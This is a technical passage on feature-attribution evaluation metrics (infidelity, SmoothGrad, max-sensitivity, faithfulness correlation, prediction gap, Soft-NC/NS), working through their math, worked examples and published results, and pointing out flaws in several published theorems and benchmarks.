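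Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this list to eight methods. They treat each method as a linear approximation to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked copies of the input and gives more weight to copies close to the original. Occlusion, KernelSHAP and LIME use squared error. The gradient-based methods match the slopes of the linear model to those of the model being explained. DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not fit the framework.

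Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If an attribution fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. For a strongly nonlinear model, then, the best attribution is defined only for a specified choice of perturbations.

### SmoothGrad and Gaussian noise

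Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging the gradient over noisy copies of an image because it made the maps look sharper. They didn't derive the method from a measure of error. Yeh and colleagues describe the attribution that minimises infidelity as "reminiscent" of SmoothGrad, which a reviewer found vague, but the relationship is exact when the noise is Gaussian.

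Let each entry of I be an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

1. The entries are independent, so E[IIᵀ] has σ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The minimiser is therefore φ* = E[IΔ]/σ².
2. f(x) is a constant and I averages to zero, so E[I·f(x)] = 0. This leaves E[IΔ] = −E[I·f(x − I)].
3. Stein's lemma states that E[I·g(I)] = σ²·E[∇g(I)] for Gaussian I, where ∇g is the gradient of g. Choose g(I) = −f(x − I). Its gradient with respect to I is ∇f(x − I), because the two minus signs cancel.
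4. Hence φ* = E[∇f(x − I)], the average gradient over noisy copies of x. This is SmoothGrad with a noise width of σ.

The lemma follows from integration by parts. In one dimension, the Gaussian density p satisfies u·p(u) = −σ²·p′(u), so the integral of u·g(u)·p(u) equals σ² times the integral of g′(u)·p(u).

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) used the same lemma to prove that SmoothGrad agrees with C-LIME. C-LIME is a version of LIME that fits a linear model to the outputs for copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. It allows an intercept and infidelity does not, but this doesn't affect the coefficients when the noise has mean zero. The proof also covers noise that is correlated between features.

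Stein's lemma requires a model without jumps. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) states it for locally Lipschitz functions, which cannot become infinitely steep near any point. ReLU networks qualify, but an ensemble of decision trees does not, because its output jumps between flat regions. SmoothGrad would give every feature of such an ensemble an attribution of zero, while the least-squares fit would still reflect the jumps.

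The equality also holds only in the limit of many draws, which SmoothGrad approaches faster than C-LIME. In the bounds that Agarwal and colleagues prove, the number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and with the number of features times that logarithm for C-LIME. In their experiments, both methods needed fewer draws than the bounds, and SmoothGrad still converged faster. So if the model has gradients, averaging them finds the minimiser for Gaussian noise with fewer draws.

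A one-feature example shows that the widths have to match. The function is f(x) = x³, evaluated at x = 1, where its gradient is 3, and the test noise is Gaussian with width 1.

| Attribution | Value | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 42 |
| SmoothGrad, width 1 | 6 | 33 |
| SmoothGrad, width 2 | 15 | 114 |

Smoothing at the width of the test gives the best possible score, while smoothing at twice that width does far worse than no smoothing.

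Other researchers hold that SmoothGrad gives up some faithfulness to obtain cleaner maps. Mehrpanah (2025), in *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations*, treats SmoothGrad as an explanation of a surrogate, a smoothed copy of the network without its fine detail. This view has some merit, because the smoothed average is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed function's gradient but a biased estimate of the original's, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. In the cubic example, the slope at the input is 3, so the smoothed average of 6 is wrong as an estimate of that slope.

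The disagreement is about which changes in the model's output an explanation should predict. The gradient is right for very small input perturbations, but the smoothed gradient better predicts how the original model, not a surrogate, responds to perturbations of about σ. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) defines fidelity as closeness to the unsmoothed map. Under that definition the unsmoothed map scores perfectly, so smoothing always lowers fidelity.

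### Max-sensitivity

Infidelity checks an explanation's predictions, whereas max-sensitivity checks its stability. In symbols,

SENS_MAX(Φ, f, x, r) = max of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Capital Φ is the attribution method, which turns a model and an input into an attribution. The double bars denote the length of a vector, and r is the radius within which the input can move.

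Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity by drawing 50 nearby inputs and taking the largest change in the attribution. A sample can miss the worst case, so this may underestimate the maximum but never overestimate it. They prefer max-sensitivity to the local Lipschitz constant, which divides each change by the distance moved, because they say sampling can estimate max-sensitivity robustly. A reviewer objected that sampling would work for the Lipschitz constant too.

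A constant explanation minimises max-sensitivity, because the difference in the formula is always zero, but it scores poorly on infidelity unless the model is close to linear. For example, assigning zero to every feature gives an infidelity of 34/7 (about 4.9) on the small model's seven removals, compared with 2/7 for occlusion.

A high max-sensitivity can indicate high infidelity. If the attributions change a lot between two nearby inputs while the model responds to perturbations in nearly the same way at both, the attributions can't predict those responses accurately at both inputs. Yeh and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the worst infidelity within the radius. The bound grows with the gap between the instability of the explanation and that of the model.

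They illustrate it with a function of two variables, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9) the value is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. But increasing b by 4, to 15.9, raises the value by 2, to 18. The gradient averaged over a wide area is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts a rise of 0.5 × 4 = 2.

### When does smoothing help?

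Two theorems about smoothed explanations generalise this example. A smoothed explanation is the weighted average of a method's explanations at points z around x, with closer points weighted more. The first theorem bounds the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation above by the weighted average of the original explanation's max-sensitivity at those points. This follows directly from the triangle inequality.

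The theorem about infidelity is more ambitious:

infidelity of the smoothed explanation at x ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) × the average infidelity of the original at nearby points.

The numerator of C1 measures how much the model's response to a perturbation varies from point to point, and the denominator measures how badly the explanations from nearby points predict the response at x. C1 is therefore small when the model's response varies little between points but its explanations vary a lot. C2 is the square of the nearby explanations' average error, divided by the average of their squared errors. It can't exceed 1, and it is small when the errors largely cancel because some explanations predict too much and others too little.

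The published condition, C1 ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), can't be right. The proof ends by dividing both sides of an inequality by 1 − 2√C1, which is valid only if that quantity is positive, so the bound needs C1 < 1/4. Above 1/4, the formula would require a squared error to be less than a negative number. The bound guarantees an improvement only if C2 + 2√C1 is also below 1. For example, C2 has to be below 0.6 when C1 = 0.04, and below 0.2 when C1 = 0.16.

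We can fix most of this problem by changing the proof slightly, applying the triangle inequality to the square roots of the average squared errors. The denominator then becomes (1 − √C1)², which is positive for every C1 below 1. At C1 = 0.16, C2 then only has to be below 0.36.

Even so, the theorem explains how smoothing can help better than it predicts whether it will. C1 and C2 are maxima over all inputs, and a NeurIPS reviewer reasonably asked whether anyone could estimate them in practice. The theorem also compares the smoothed explanation's infidelity with the average infidelity of its neighbours, not with that of the original explanation at x, although Yeh and colleagues state that the last two are usually very close.

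Smoothing trades stability against accuracy only indirectly, through the smoothing width. *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties* (2024) instead combines the desired properties into a single objective and searches for the explanation that optimises it. The researchers found that SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP do not reliably reach the optimum and do not let the user choose which property takes priority.

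### The scores from 2019

Yeh and colleagues scored explanations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, averaging over 50 images. They rescaled each attribution by its best-fitting constant, then estimated its infidelity using 1,000 perturbations. For baseline-oriented attributions, they used square removal, which sets a randomly placed square of pixels to zero. The squares were 1 to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, 1 to 15 on CIFAR-10 and 10 to 30 on ImageNet. They chose squares because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the surrounding pixels remain.

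| Attribution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not run |
| Minimiser for square removal | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

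Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. "Gradient" here means gradient times input, its baseline-oriented form. The table has no error bars, so the difference between 15.99 and 16.03 on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that the gradient beats integrated gradients.

The minimiser comes first on every dataset because Yeh and colleagues fitted it to this test. They computed it by solving the test's least-squares equations on 20,000 random squares, then scored it on 1,000 more from the same distribution. Apart from sampling error, no other attribution could have scored better, regardless of what the model had learned or whether blacking out squares is a sensible perturbation. When they scored with the Shapley kernel instead, SHAP came first because it minimises infidelity under that kernel. KernelSHAP probably comes second under square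 removal because it also fits squared errors over removals, though of different sets.

The minimiser's infidelity of 0.46 on MNIST is close to the lowest that any attribution could achieve for square removal, so about a quarter of integrated gradients' 1.88 is unavoidable error. The rest comes from using an attribution that does not suit these perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the unavoidable share is only about a seventh.

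The minimiser also takes a lot of computation. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so E[IIᵀ] would have about 2.5 billion entries. Yeh and colleagues grouped ImageNet pixels into 2 by 2 blocks, which makes the matrix 16 times smaller. They left KernelSHAP out of the ImageNet comparison because its regression produced only noise at that scale. The minimiser is not always stable either. On ImageNet, its max-sensitivity was 1.33, the highest of the methods they tested, compared with 1.16 for the gradient.

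For local attributions they used only MNIST and a different perturbation, the noisy baseline.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Infidelity after smoothing | Max-sensitivity | Max-sensitivity after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.52 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 1.84 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Minimiser for the noisy baseline | 0.51 | not run | 0.35 | not run |

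Smoothing more than halved the gradient's infidelity, but this is not the Stein result at work. The smoothing noise was uniform, within 0.2 of each pixel's value, and the perturbations did not have mean zero. As the paper defines it, the noisy baseline sets I to x minus a noisy copy of the baseline, so the perturbed input is always a black image plus noise. Applying Stein's lemma to Gaussian noise of this kind gives a minimiser of

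φ* = g + c·(x − x0),

where x0 is the baseline, g is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the baseline, and c is a number that makes completeness nearly hold. The gradient at the digit itself does not appear in this formula. It is a poor guide to what happens when the whole digit disappears, and its infidelity of 4.12 reflects that.

The smoothing radius was probably too small as well. When Yeh and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 2 on MNIST, infidelity first fell and then rose, as in the cubic example. A reviewer estimated from their plot that the best radius is about 1, five times the radius used in the table, so the comparison may understate how much smoothing can reduce infidelity.

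They conclude that smoothing improved both metrics for every method on every dataset, which holds to two decimal places in all but two cases. Guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet stayed at 0.15, and the gradient's max-sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15.

Changing the model had a larger effect than smoothing. Yeh and colleagues repeated the square-removal test on an MNIST network with adversarial training, which trains a model to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. The gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 on the ordinary network to 0.36, and integrated gradients' from 1.78 to 0.21. The minimiser's score fell by a similar factor, from 0.46 to 0.06. The scores fell because the new network was easier to approximate with a linear function or because its outputs varied less, not because the attribution methods had improved. Which of the two explanations is right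 can't be determined from infidelity alone.

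## Which other metrics use random perturbations, and how do their scoring rules differ?

Dividing each infidelity by the variance of the observed changes would help to show why the adversarially trained MNIST network scored lower than the ordinary one. A relative of infidelity does exactly that. It masks random sets of features, uses the attributions to predict the model's output under each mask, and reports R², the share of the variance in the outputs that the predictions account for:

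R² = 1 − E[(f(x_S) − f̂(S))²] / Var(f(x_S)).

Here S is a random set of features, x_S is the input with those features set to their baselines, and f̂(S) is the predicted output, equal to f(x) minus the attributions of the features in S. The original score f(x) cancels out of the prediction error, so the numerator is the infidelity. Across the seven equally likely removals, the outputs of the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 have a variance of 6/7. Occlusion has an infidelity of 2/7, which gives an R² of 0.67, and integrated gradients has an infidelity of 1/7, which gives an R² of 0.83.

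R² has no units, which makes it safer than infidelity for comparing models. If the two MNIST networks had the same R², the adversarially trained network's lower infidelity would only mean that its outputs varied less. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average output. R² has no lower limit, and giving every feature of the small model an attribution of zero yields −4.67. The highest possible R² for these removals is 0.90 without an intercept and 0.94 with one.

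Other relatives change the perturbation, the role of the attribution, or the comparison.

| Metric | Change to the input | What the attribution supplies | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features go to zero | The sum over the removed features | Pearson correlation |
| Infidelity | Any chosen random perturbation | The predicted change | Average squared error |
| R² under random masks | Random sets of features go to a baseline | The predicted output | Squared error relative to variance |
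| Faithfulness estimate | Each feature goes in turn | That feature's attribution | Correlation across features |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one fixed size go to a baseline | The sum over the removed features | Pearson correlation |
| Prediction gap | Noise on the top k features, or on all the others | The choice of features | Average size of the output change |
| Soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Random words go blank | The probability for each word | Relative shift in the output distribution |

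### Removing one feature at a time

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features from a classifier's input and measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. They then correlated the drops with the attributions. They describe this in words, but as a formula the faithfulness estimate is

corr over i of (φi, f(x) − f(x with feature i removed)).

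They used it to compare LIME and SHAP with their own self-explaining networks, which are built to produce relevance scores along with each prediction. The comparison used tables from the UCI repository, a public collection of small datasets.

If each feature is removed once, on its own, the faithfulness estimate is the same as sensitivity-n's correlation at n = 1, with no sampling. As before, occlusion scores a perfect 1 (given the same baseline and model score), and the test can't detect interactions between features. For a table with ten columns, the correlation also uses only ten points.

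The DFKI catalogue also separates metrics that use the raw attribution vector from those that first scale it by the size of the perturbation. With the raw vector, a local attribution can fail because of its units, even when it is correct. In the investor example, removing the first investment lowers the final capital by 105,000 dollars and removing the second lowers it by 10,000, while the gradient is (1.05, 10). The correlation between the gradient and these drops is −1, even though the gradient describes this linear model perfectly. Gradient times input has a correlation of +1.

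### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, remove several features together. For a fixed set size, their metric is

μF = corr over S of (sum of φi over S, f(x) − f(x with the features in S at their baselines)).

Some later work calls Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness metric μFidelity. Their paper cites Yeh and colleagues for the idea of faithfulness, but the metric's formula is much closer to sensitivity-n. The main differences are that μFidelity uses a single set size, while sensitivity-n gives a curve over many sizes, and that its baseline need not be zero. Bhatt and colleagues mention three alternatives: an input on which the model's output is near zero, the mean of the training data, and a replacement from a generative model. They sample the sets at random and warn that the estimate may be inaccurate.

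Their stated requirement is that the output change be proportional to the summed attributions. Pearson correlation is looser because it also allows a constant offset, so occlusion and integrated gradients both reach a correlation of 1 on the small model at n = 2, although neither satisfies sensitivity-2. Occlusion predicts drops of (3, 3, 2) and integrated gradients (2.5, 2.5, 1), against observed drops of (3, 3, 1). Occlusion's predictions match the observed drops only after we double them and subtract 3, and a reader couldn't work out that adjustment from the attribution (2, 1, 1) alone. Any attribution that gives features 2 and 3 the same value and feature 1 a larger one gets a perfect correlation here. Squared error distinguishes the two methods, with an infidelity of 1/3 for occlusion and 1/6 for integrated gradients.

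Pearson correlation is undefined when one of the series is constant. For example, an attribution of (1, 1, 1) predicts a drop of 2 for every pair, so its correlation can't be computed. Its infidelity is 1, because the error is 1 for every pair.

### Squared error, Pearson correlation and rank correlation

Rank correlation replaces the predicted and observed changes with their ranks by size, then correlates the ranks. Tied values share the average of their ranks. The table compares the scoring rules on all seven removals and includes the attribution that minimises infidelity and the absurd attribution (100, 2, 1).

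| Attribution | Infidelity | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (2, 1, 1) | 0.286 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Integrated gradients (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.143 | 0.966 | 0.943 |
| Minimiser (2.125, 0.625, 0.625) | 0.089 | 0.961 | 0.943 |
| (100, 2, 1) | 5,573 | 0.940 | 0.926 |

The absurd attribution scores higher than occlusion on both correlations. Any removal that includes feature 1 lowers the score by 2 or 3, and every other removal lowers it by 1. An attribution that separates these two groups will correlate well, even if its values are far from correct. Pearson correlation also ranks integrated gradients slightly above the minimiser, because the minimiser is fitted without an offset.

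Squared error is the right rule if people will read the attributions as amounts, for example to say that a missed payment lowered a credit score by 40 points. It also gives every perturbation its own error, so an evaluator can see which removals have large errors, whereas a correlation gives one value for the whole set. Shanklin and colleagues make a related distinction between metrics that average an assessment of each comparison and metrics that correlate the two series as a whole.

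Bhatt and colleagues met another limitation of correlation when they tried to combine several explanations into a better one. They did this for stability and for simplicity, but left out faithfulness as "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate". Combining is easy with squared error. Infidelity is a convex function of the attribution, so the average of two attributions never has a higher infidelity than the average of their scores. On the small model, the average of occlusion and integrated gradients is (2, 0.75, 0.75). Its infidelity of 0.107 is lower than that of either method, because the two make opposite errors.

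Rank correlation discards the most information, but for a given attribution in a two-class model, it is the same whether the output is a logit or a probability. The probability always rises with the logit, so the observed changes keep the same order. Infidelity and Pearson correlation can change a lot between the two. Rank correlation is also less affected by a single extreme perturbation. However, it gives small differences as much weight as large ones. At n = 2, the attribution (100, 2, 1) has a Pearson correlation of almost exactly 1 but a rank correlation of only 0.87, because it predicts drops of 102 and 101 for two removals that have equal effects.

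The choice of scoring rule is separate from the choice of perturbations. For example, Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, lets users replace the squared error in infidelity with another loss function.

### Optimal scaling

A compromise between squared error and correlation is to multiply the attribution by the constant that suits it best, then measure the squared error that remains. Write p for the predicted change and Δ for the observed change. Multiplying every attribution by β multiplies every prediction by β, so the infidelity becomes

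E[(βp − Δ)²] = β²E[p²] − 2βE[pΔ] + E[Δ²].

The slope of this expression in β is 2βE[p²] − 2E[pΔ], which is zero at

β = E[pΔ] / E[p²].

Putting this value back into the expression gives the remaining error,

E[Δ²] − E[pΔ]² / E[p²].

The *Metrics* documentation for Captum, a widely used explanation library, lists the same β as an option for making infidelity "invariant to constant scaling". Yeh and colleagues scaled their attributions this way in 2019, so their published scores measure the error that remains after scaling.

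Over the seven removals, occlusion's products pΔ sum to 38 and its squares p² sum to 44. For integrated gradients, the sums are 30 and 27. The squared observed drops sum to 34 for both methods.

| Attribution | Infidelity | β | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.286 | 0.864 | 0.169 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.143 | 1.111 | 0.095 |
| Minimiser | 0.089 | 1 | 0.089 |
| (100, 2, 1) | 5,573 | 0.027 | 0.479 |

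Rescaling can't reduce the minimiser's error, which is already the lowest possible. It cuts occlusion's error by two-fifths, but the rescaled attribution, (1.73, 0.86, 0.86), gets all seven removals wrong, while the original got five exactly right.

The error that remains after optimal scaling is E[Δ²]·(1 − c²), where c = E[pΔ] / √(E[p²]·E[Δ²]). Pearson correlation has the same form as c, except that it first subtracts the mean from each series. Optimal scaling therefore fits a line through the origin, while Pearson correlation allows an offset. This is why (100, 2, 1) has a high Pearson correlation but a large error after optimal scaling. β has to be tiny to bring the prediction for feature 1 down to a sensible size, so the predicted drop for removing feature 2 is only 0.05 when the true drop is 1. An offset of about 1 would almost eliminate that error.

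There is a good case for scaling, because the raw infidelity of many heatmaps depends heavily on an arbitrary constant. Heatmap software often stretches attributions to fit between 0 and 1, and methods such as guided backpropagation produce numbers with no natural unit. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) compares two methods that move an image in small steps to raise a class score and use the total movement as the attribution. The new method, PullbackAscent, lowered mean infidelity by factors of 2.8 to 5.5 relative to the older GradientAscent. But the movement depends on the step size, typically 20, and the number of steps, typically five, so without scaling, a large difference in infidelity could come from the length of the attributions as well as their direction. The paper also reports faithfulness correlation, which length does not affect.

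Scaling ignores the overall size of the effects. After scaling, (200, 100, 100) scores the same as (2, 1, 1), so a low remaining error doesn't show whether the attributions satisfy completeness. The scaling constant β also differs between inputs. A method could get the proportions right within each loan application and still assign 5 to a feature in one application and 50 to the same feature in another, even though the effects were equal. A reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the feature had a larger effect in the second application, and couldn't correct the attributions without the observed changes, which are needed to find β.

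Rescaling can also discard an attribution's sign. The attribution (−2, −1, −1) means that every feature lowered the small model's score, when in fact every feature raised it. Its best β is −0.864, which leaves an error of 0.169, the same as occlusion's. Captum's code places no lower limit on β, so it would give the two attributions equal scores. Requiring β to be at least zero fixes this. The reversed attribution would then get β = 0 and a remaining error of E[Δ²], here 34/7 or about 4.86, which is the worst score possible after scaling. attribench, a benchmarking library for attributions, already gives that score to an attribution made up entirely of zeros. Publishing β next to the remaining error would reveal both problems without extra computation.

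### When the attribution chooses the perturbation

So far, the perturbations have been the same for every attribution. Some metrics add randomness to a test that works more like ranked deletion.

The prediction-gap metrics come from OpenXAI, a benchmark of explanation methods released in 2022 and aimed mainly at tabular data. They add a little Gaussian noise to some features and hold the rest fixed. The prediction gap on important features is

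PGI = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|],

where x′ has noise on the k features that the attribution ranks highest. The prediction gap on unimportant features, PGU, has the same formula with noise on all the other features. A faithful attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

PGI uses the attribution only to choose which features receive random noise, not to predict how the output will change. On the small model with k = 1 and noise of width σ, occlusion, integrated gradients and the attribution (100, 2, 1) all select feature 1, which has a slope of 2, so all three have a PGI of about 1.6σ. PGI also takes the absolute value of each change, so it can't test whether an attribution has the right sign.

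Soft normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency (Soft-NC and Soft-NS) use the size of each attribution as well as the order. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, credit them to Zhao and Shan (2024). They apply to language models, which represent each word or word fragment as a vector called an embedding, and they require an attribution si between 0 and 1 for every word.

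1. For sufficiency, keep each word's embedding with probability si and set it to zero otherwise. For comprehensiveness, keep it with probability 1 − si.
2. Run the model on the altered text and record the probabilities it gives to every possible next token.
3. Measure how far these probabilities have moved from the original ones, using the Hellinger distance, H = √(Σ(√pj − √qj)²) / √2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.
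4. Divide by H0, the distance that results from setting the whole input to zero.

The two scores are

Soft-NS = max(0, H0 − H_keep) / H0 and Soft-NC = H_remove / H0,

where H_keep is the distance when important words tend to stay and H_remove the distance when they tend to go. Higher is better for both. The aim was to avoid the unnatural inputs that come from deleting all the top-ranked words at once, although each draw still blanks some words completely.

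These metrics use the attribution only to set the masking probabilities, whereas infidelity uses it only to compute the predicted change. The difference matters because, under these metrics, an attribution with larger values changes how much text the model receives.

We can apply the same idea to the small model, using its score in place of token probabilities. Halving the attributions to fit the range gives (1, 0.5, 0.5) for occlusion and (1, 0.25, 0.25) for integrated gradients. In the sufficiency test, occlusion keeps 2 features on average and the model's average score is 2.25, while integrated gradients keeps 1.5 features and the average score is 2.06. In the comprehensiveness test, occlusion removes more features and the score drops by 2.75 on average, compared with 2.44 for integrated gradients. Occlusion scores higher on both tests only because its attributions are larger. Giving every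 word an attribution of 1 would do better still. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text and the comprehensiveness test would remove it all, so the attribution would score 1 on both metrics without distinguishing between words.

### The 2026 correction

Huang and Chan found the same problem in practice. These are some of their results for the original metrics, on IMDB film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Value zeroing is a form of occlusion inside the network, and Grad-ELLM is their own method.

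| Attribution | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Random numbers score better than every established method in the table on Soft-NS, because they keep about four times as many words as integrated gradients. The evidence that word count affects the score is weaker for Soft-NC, where random numbers remove 80 words on average but score no better than integrated gradients, which removes 18.

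Their correction fixes the expected share of words, π, in advance. It raises each attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each method and text so that

(1/m) · Σ si^α = π,

where m is the number of words. A computer finds α by trial and error, since a larger α always lowers the average of numbers between 0 and 1. The corrected metrics, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, are the original ones applied to the transformed attributions. For sufficiency, π is the expected share of words kept, and for comprehensiveness it is the expected share removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks each, and report the area under the curve. An attribution of 0.99 for every word now becomes π for every word, so it no longer earns a high score by keeping nearly everything.

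Like optimal scaling, the correction can hide differences between methods. On the small model, a target of π = 2/3 leaves occlusion's (1, 0.5, 0.5) unchanged and turns integrated gradients' (1, 0.25, 0.25) into the same numbers, with α = 1/2. The two methods then get identical scores, although their infidelities differ by a factor of two. Huang and Chan's description of high-scoring attributions as well-calibrated probabilities of importance can therefore apply only to the transformed numbers. The raw ones could be far from calibrated and still score well, because α adjusts them.

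The test can either recompute the model's attention for each altered text or reuse the attention pattern from the original text. Recomputing includes the effect of words on how the model combines information, while reusing the pattern isolates the content that each word contributes. The main results use recomputed attention and cover Llama and Mistral models on five datasets.

With the correction, random numbers have the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both models, as they should. But their average π-Soft-NC is still higher than that of three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random numbers only when π is above about 0.5, and Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because the tasks need a lot of context or because the methods order the top words badly.

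Grad-ELLM has the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models, but on one of them its lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Grad-ELLM scored 2.40 on it, while no method exceeded 1 on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.55, below attention weights and value zeroing, which both average 0.57. Soft-NC can exceed 1 when a partly blank text changes the model's output more than a fully blank one does. Dividing by H0, which was meant to put texts on a common scale, gives the most weight to texts where H0 is small.

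## What do the metrics assume about linearity?

Infidelity, sensitivity-n and the other metrics that add up attributions compute the predicted change as Iᵀφ, where φ is the attribution and I the perturbation. This expression is linear in I, so doubling the perturbation doubles the predicted change, and the prediction for two perturbations together is the sum of their separate predictions. The metrics also use the same attribution, with one number per feature, for every perturbation.

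An attribution has an infidelity of zero only if f(x) − f(x − I) = Iᵀφ for every perturbation that the distribution can produce. The model has to be linear only over those perturbations. This requirement differs between tests that add noise and tests that remove features.

### Linear near the input, or additive over removals

Small noise tests whether the model is close to linear near the input. Every differentiable model is, if the noise is small enough. For the small model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1),

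f(x) − f(x − I) = 2·I1 + I2 + I3 − I2·I3.

The gradient (2, 1, 1) predicts the first three terms but not the last. With independent Gaussian noise of width σ, its infidelity is σ⁴, while the variance of the observed changes is 6σ² + σ⁴. Infidelity is less than 0.01% of that variance at σ = 0.02 and one seventh of it at σ = 1. The interaction between features 2 and 3 is equally strong in both tests, but it contributes very little to the observed changes when the noise is small.

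Removing features tests whether the model is additive over removals, meaning that the drop from removing any set of features equals the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. An additive model can have any amount of curvature in a single feature, because the test compares only two values of that feature, the actual one and the baseline. For example, f = x1² + x2² at (1, 1) drops by 1 if either feature is set to zero and by 2 if both are. The attribution (1, 1) predicts all three drops exactly. For small noise, the best attribution is close to the gradient, (2, 2), which would predict twice the true drop for every removal.

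### Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4

Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that the five methods they compared satisfy sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. They add that in this case all five methods give the same attributions.

For the "if" part, suppose f is a sum of terms ai·xi plus a constant. The slope in feature i is ai everywhere, so gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give ai·xi. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP give the same result because they differ from the gradient only at nonlinear units, and this model has none. Removing a set of features lowers the score by the sum of their ai·xi, as sensitivity-n requires.

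The "only if" part uses two interacting features, i and j.

1. If the model is not linear, then for some pair, removing both features changes the score by a different amount from the sum of the two separate changes.
2. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's attribution to equal its separate change.
3. Sensitivity-2 requires the two attributions to sum to the joint change.
4. By step 1, these requirements contradict each other.

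In the small model, features 2 and 3 are such a pair. Ancona and colleagues explain the problem by a lack of degrees of freedom. Three features can be removed in seven combinations, and twenty in 1,048,575, but the attribution has only one number per feature to match the effects of all these removals.

Step 1 is wrong as stated, because a model can be nonlinear and still have no such pair. An example is f = |x1| + |x2|, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. With a baseline of zero, removing feature i lowers the score by |xi|, and all five methods give it an attribution of |xi|. They therefore satisfy sensitivity-n for every n on this nonlinear model, so the "only if" part of the proposition is false. The proof instead shows that the methods fail on models that are not additive over removals.

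Even with that correction, a single input may have no pair that reveals the problem. For example, the model (1 − x1)(1 − x2)(1 − x3) scores 0 at (1, 1, 1). The score stays at 0 when one or two features are set to zero, and rises to 1 only when all three are.

Both gaps are easy to fix. Sensitivity-1 requires each attribution to equal the drop in the model's output when that feature alone is removed. The conditions for larger n then require the drop from removing several features together to equal the sum of their separate drops. So, at a given input, some attribution satisfies sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is additive over removals there. This version covers any attribution method, including those devised since 2017.

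The near-perfect correlations for the shallow film-review network suggest that the words contributed additively. They don't show that the network was linear in each word, although the agreement between gradient times input and occlusion suggests that it was.

### The infidelity floor

When the model isn't additive over the perturbations, even the best attribution, φ*, has nonzero infidelity. This value is the infidelity floor. Every other attribution's infidelity is the floor plus a penalty for its distance from φ*.

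1. Write the attribution as φ = φ* + δ, where δ is its difference from the minimiser.
2. Its error on one perturbation is then (Iᵀφ* − Δ) + Iᵀδ, where Δ is the observed change.
3. Squaring and averaging gives three terms: INFD(φ*), 2δᵀE[I(Iᵀφ* − Δ)] and δᵀE[IIᵀ]δ.
4. The middle term is zero, because E[I(Iᵀφ* − Δ)] = 0 is the equation that defines the minimiser.

This leaves

INFD(φ) = INFD(φ*) + (φ − φ*)ᵀE[IIᵀ](φ − φ*).

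The first term depends on the model, the input and the perturbation distribution. Only the second term, the excess, depends on the attribution, so only it measures the quality of the explanation. If several attributions tie for the minimum, the equation holds for any of them.

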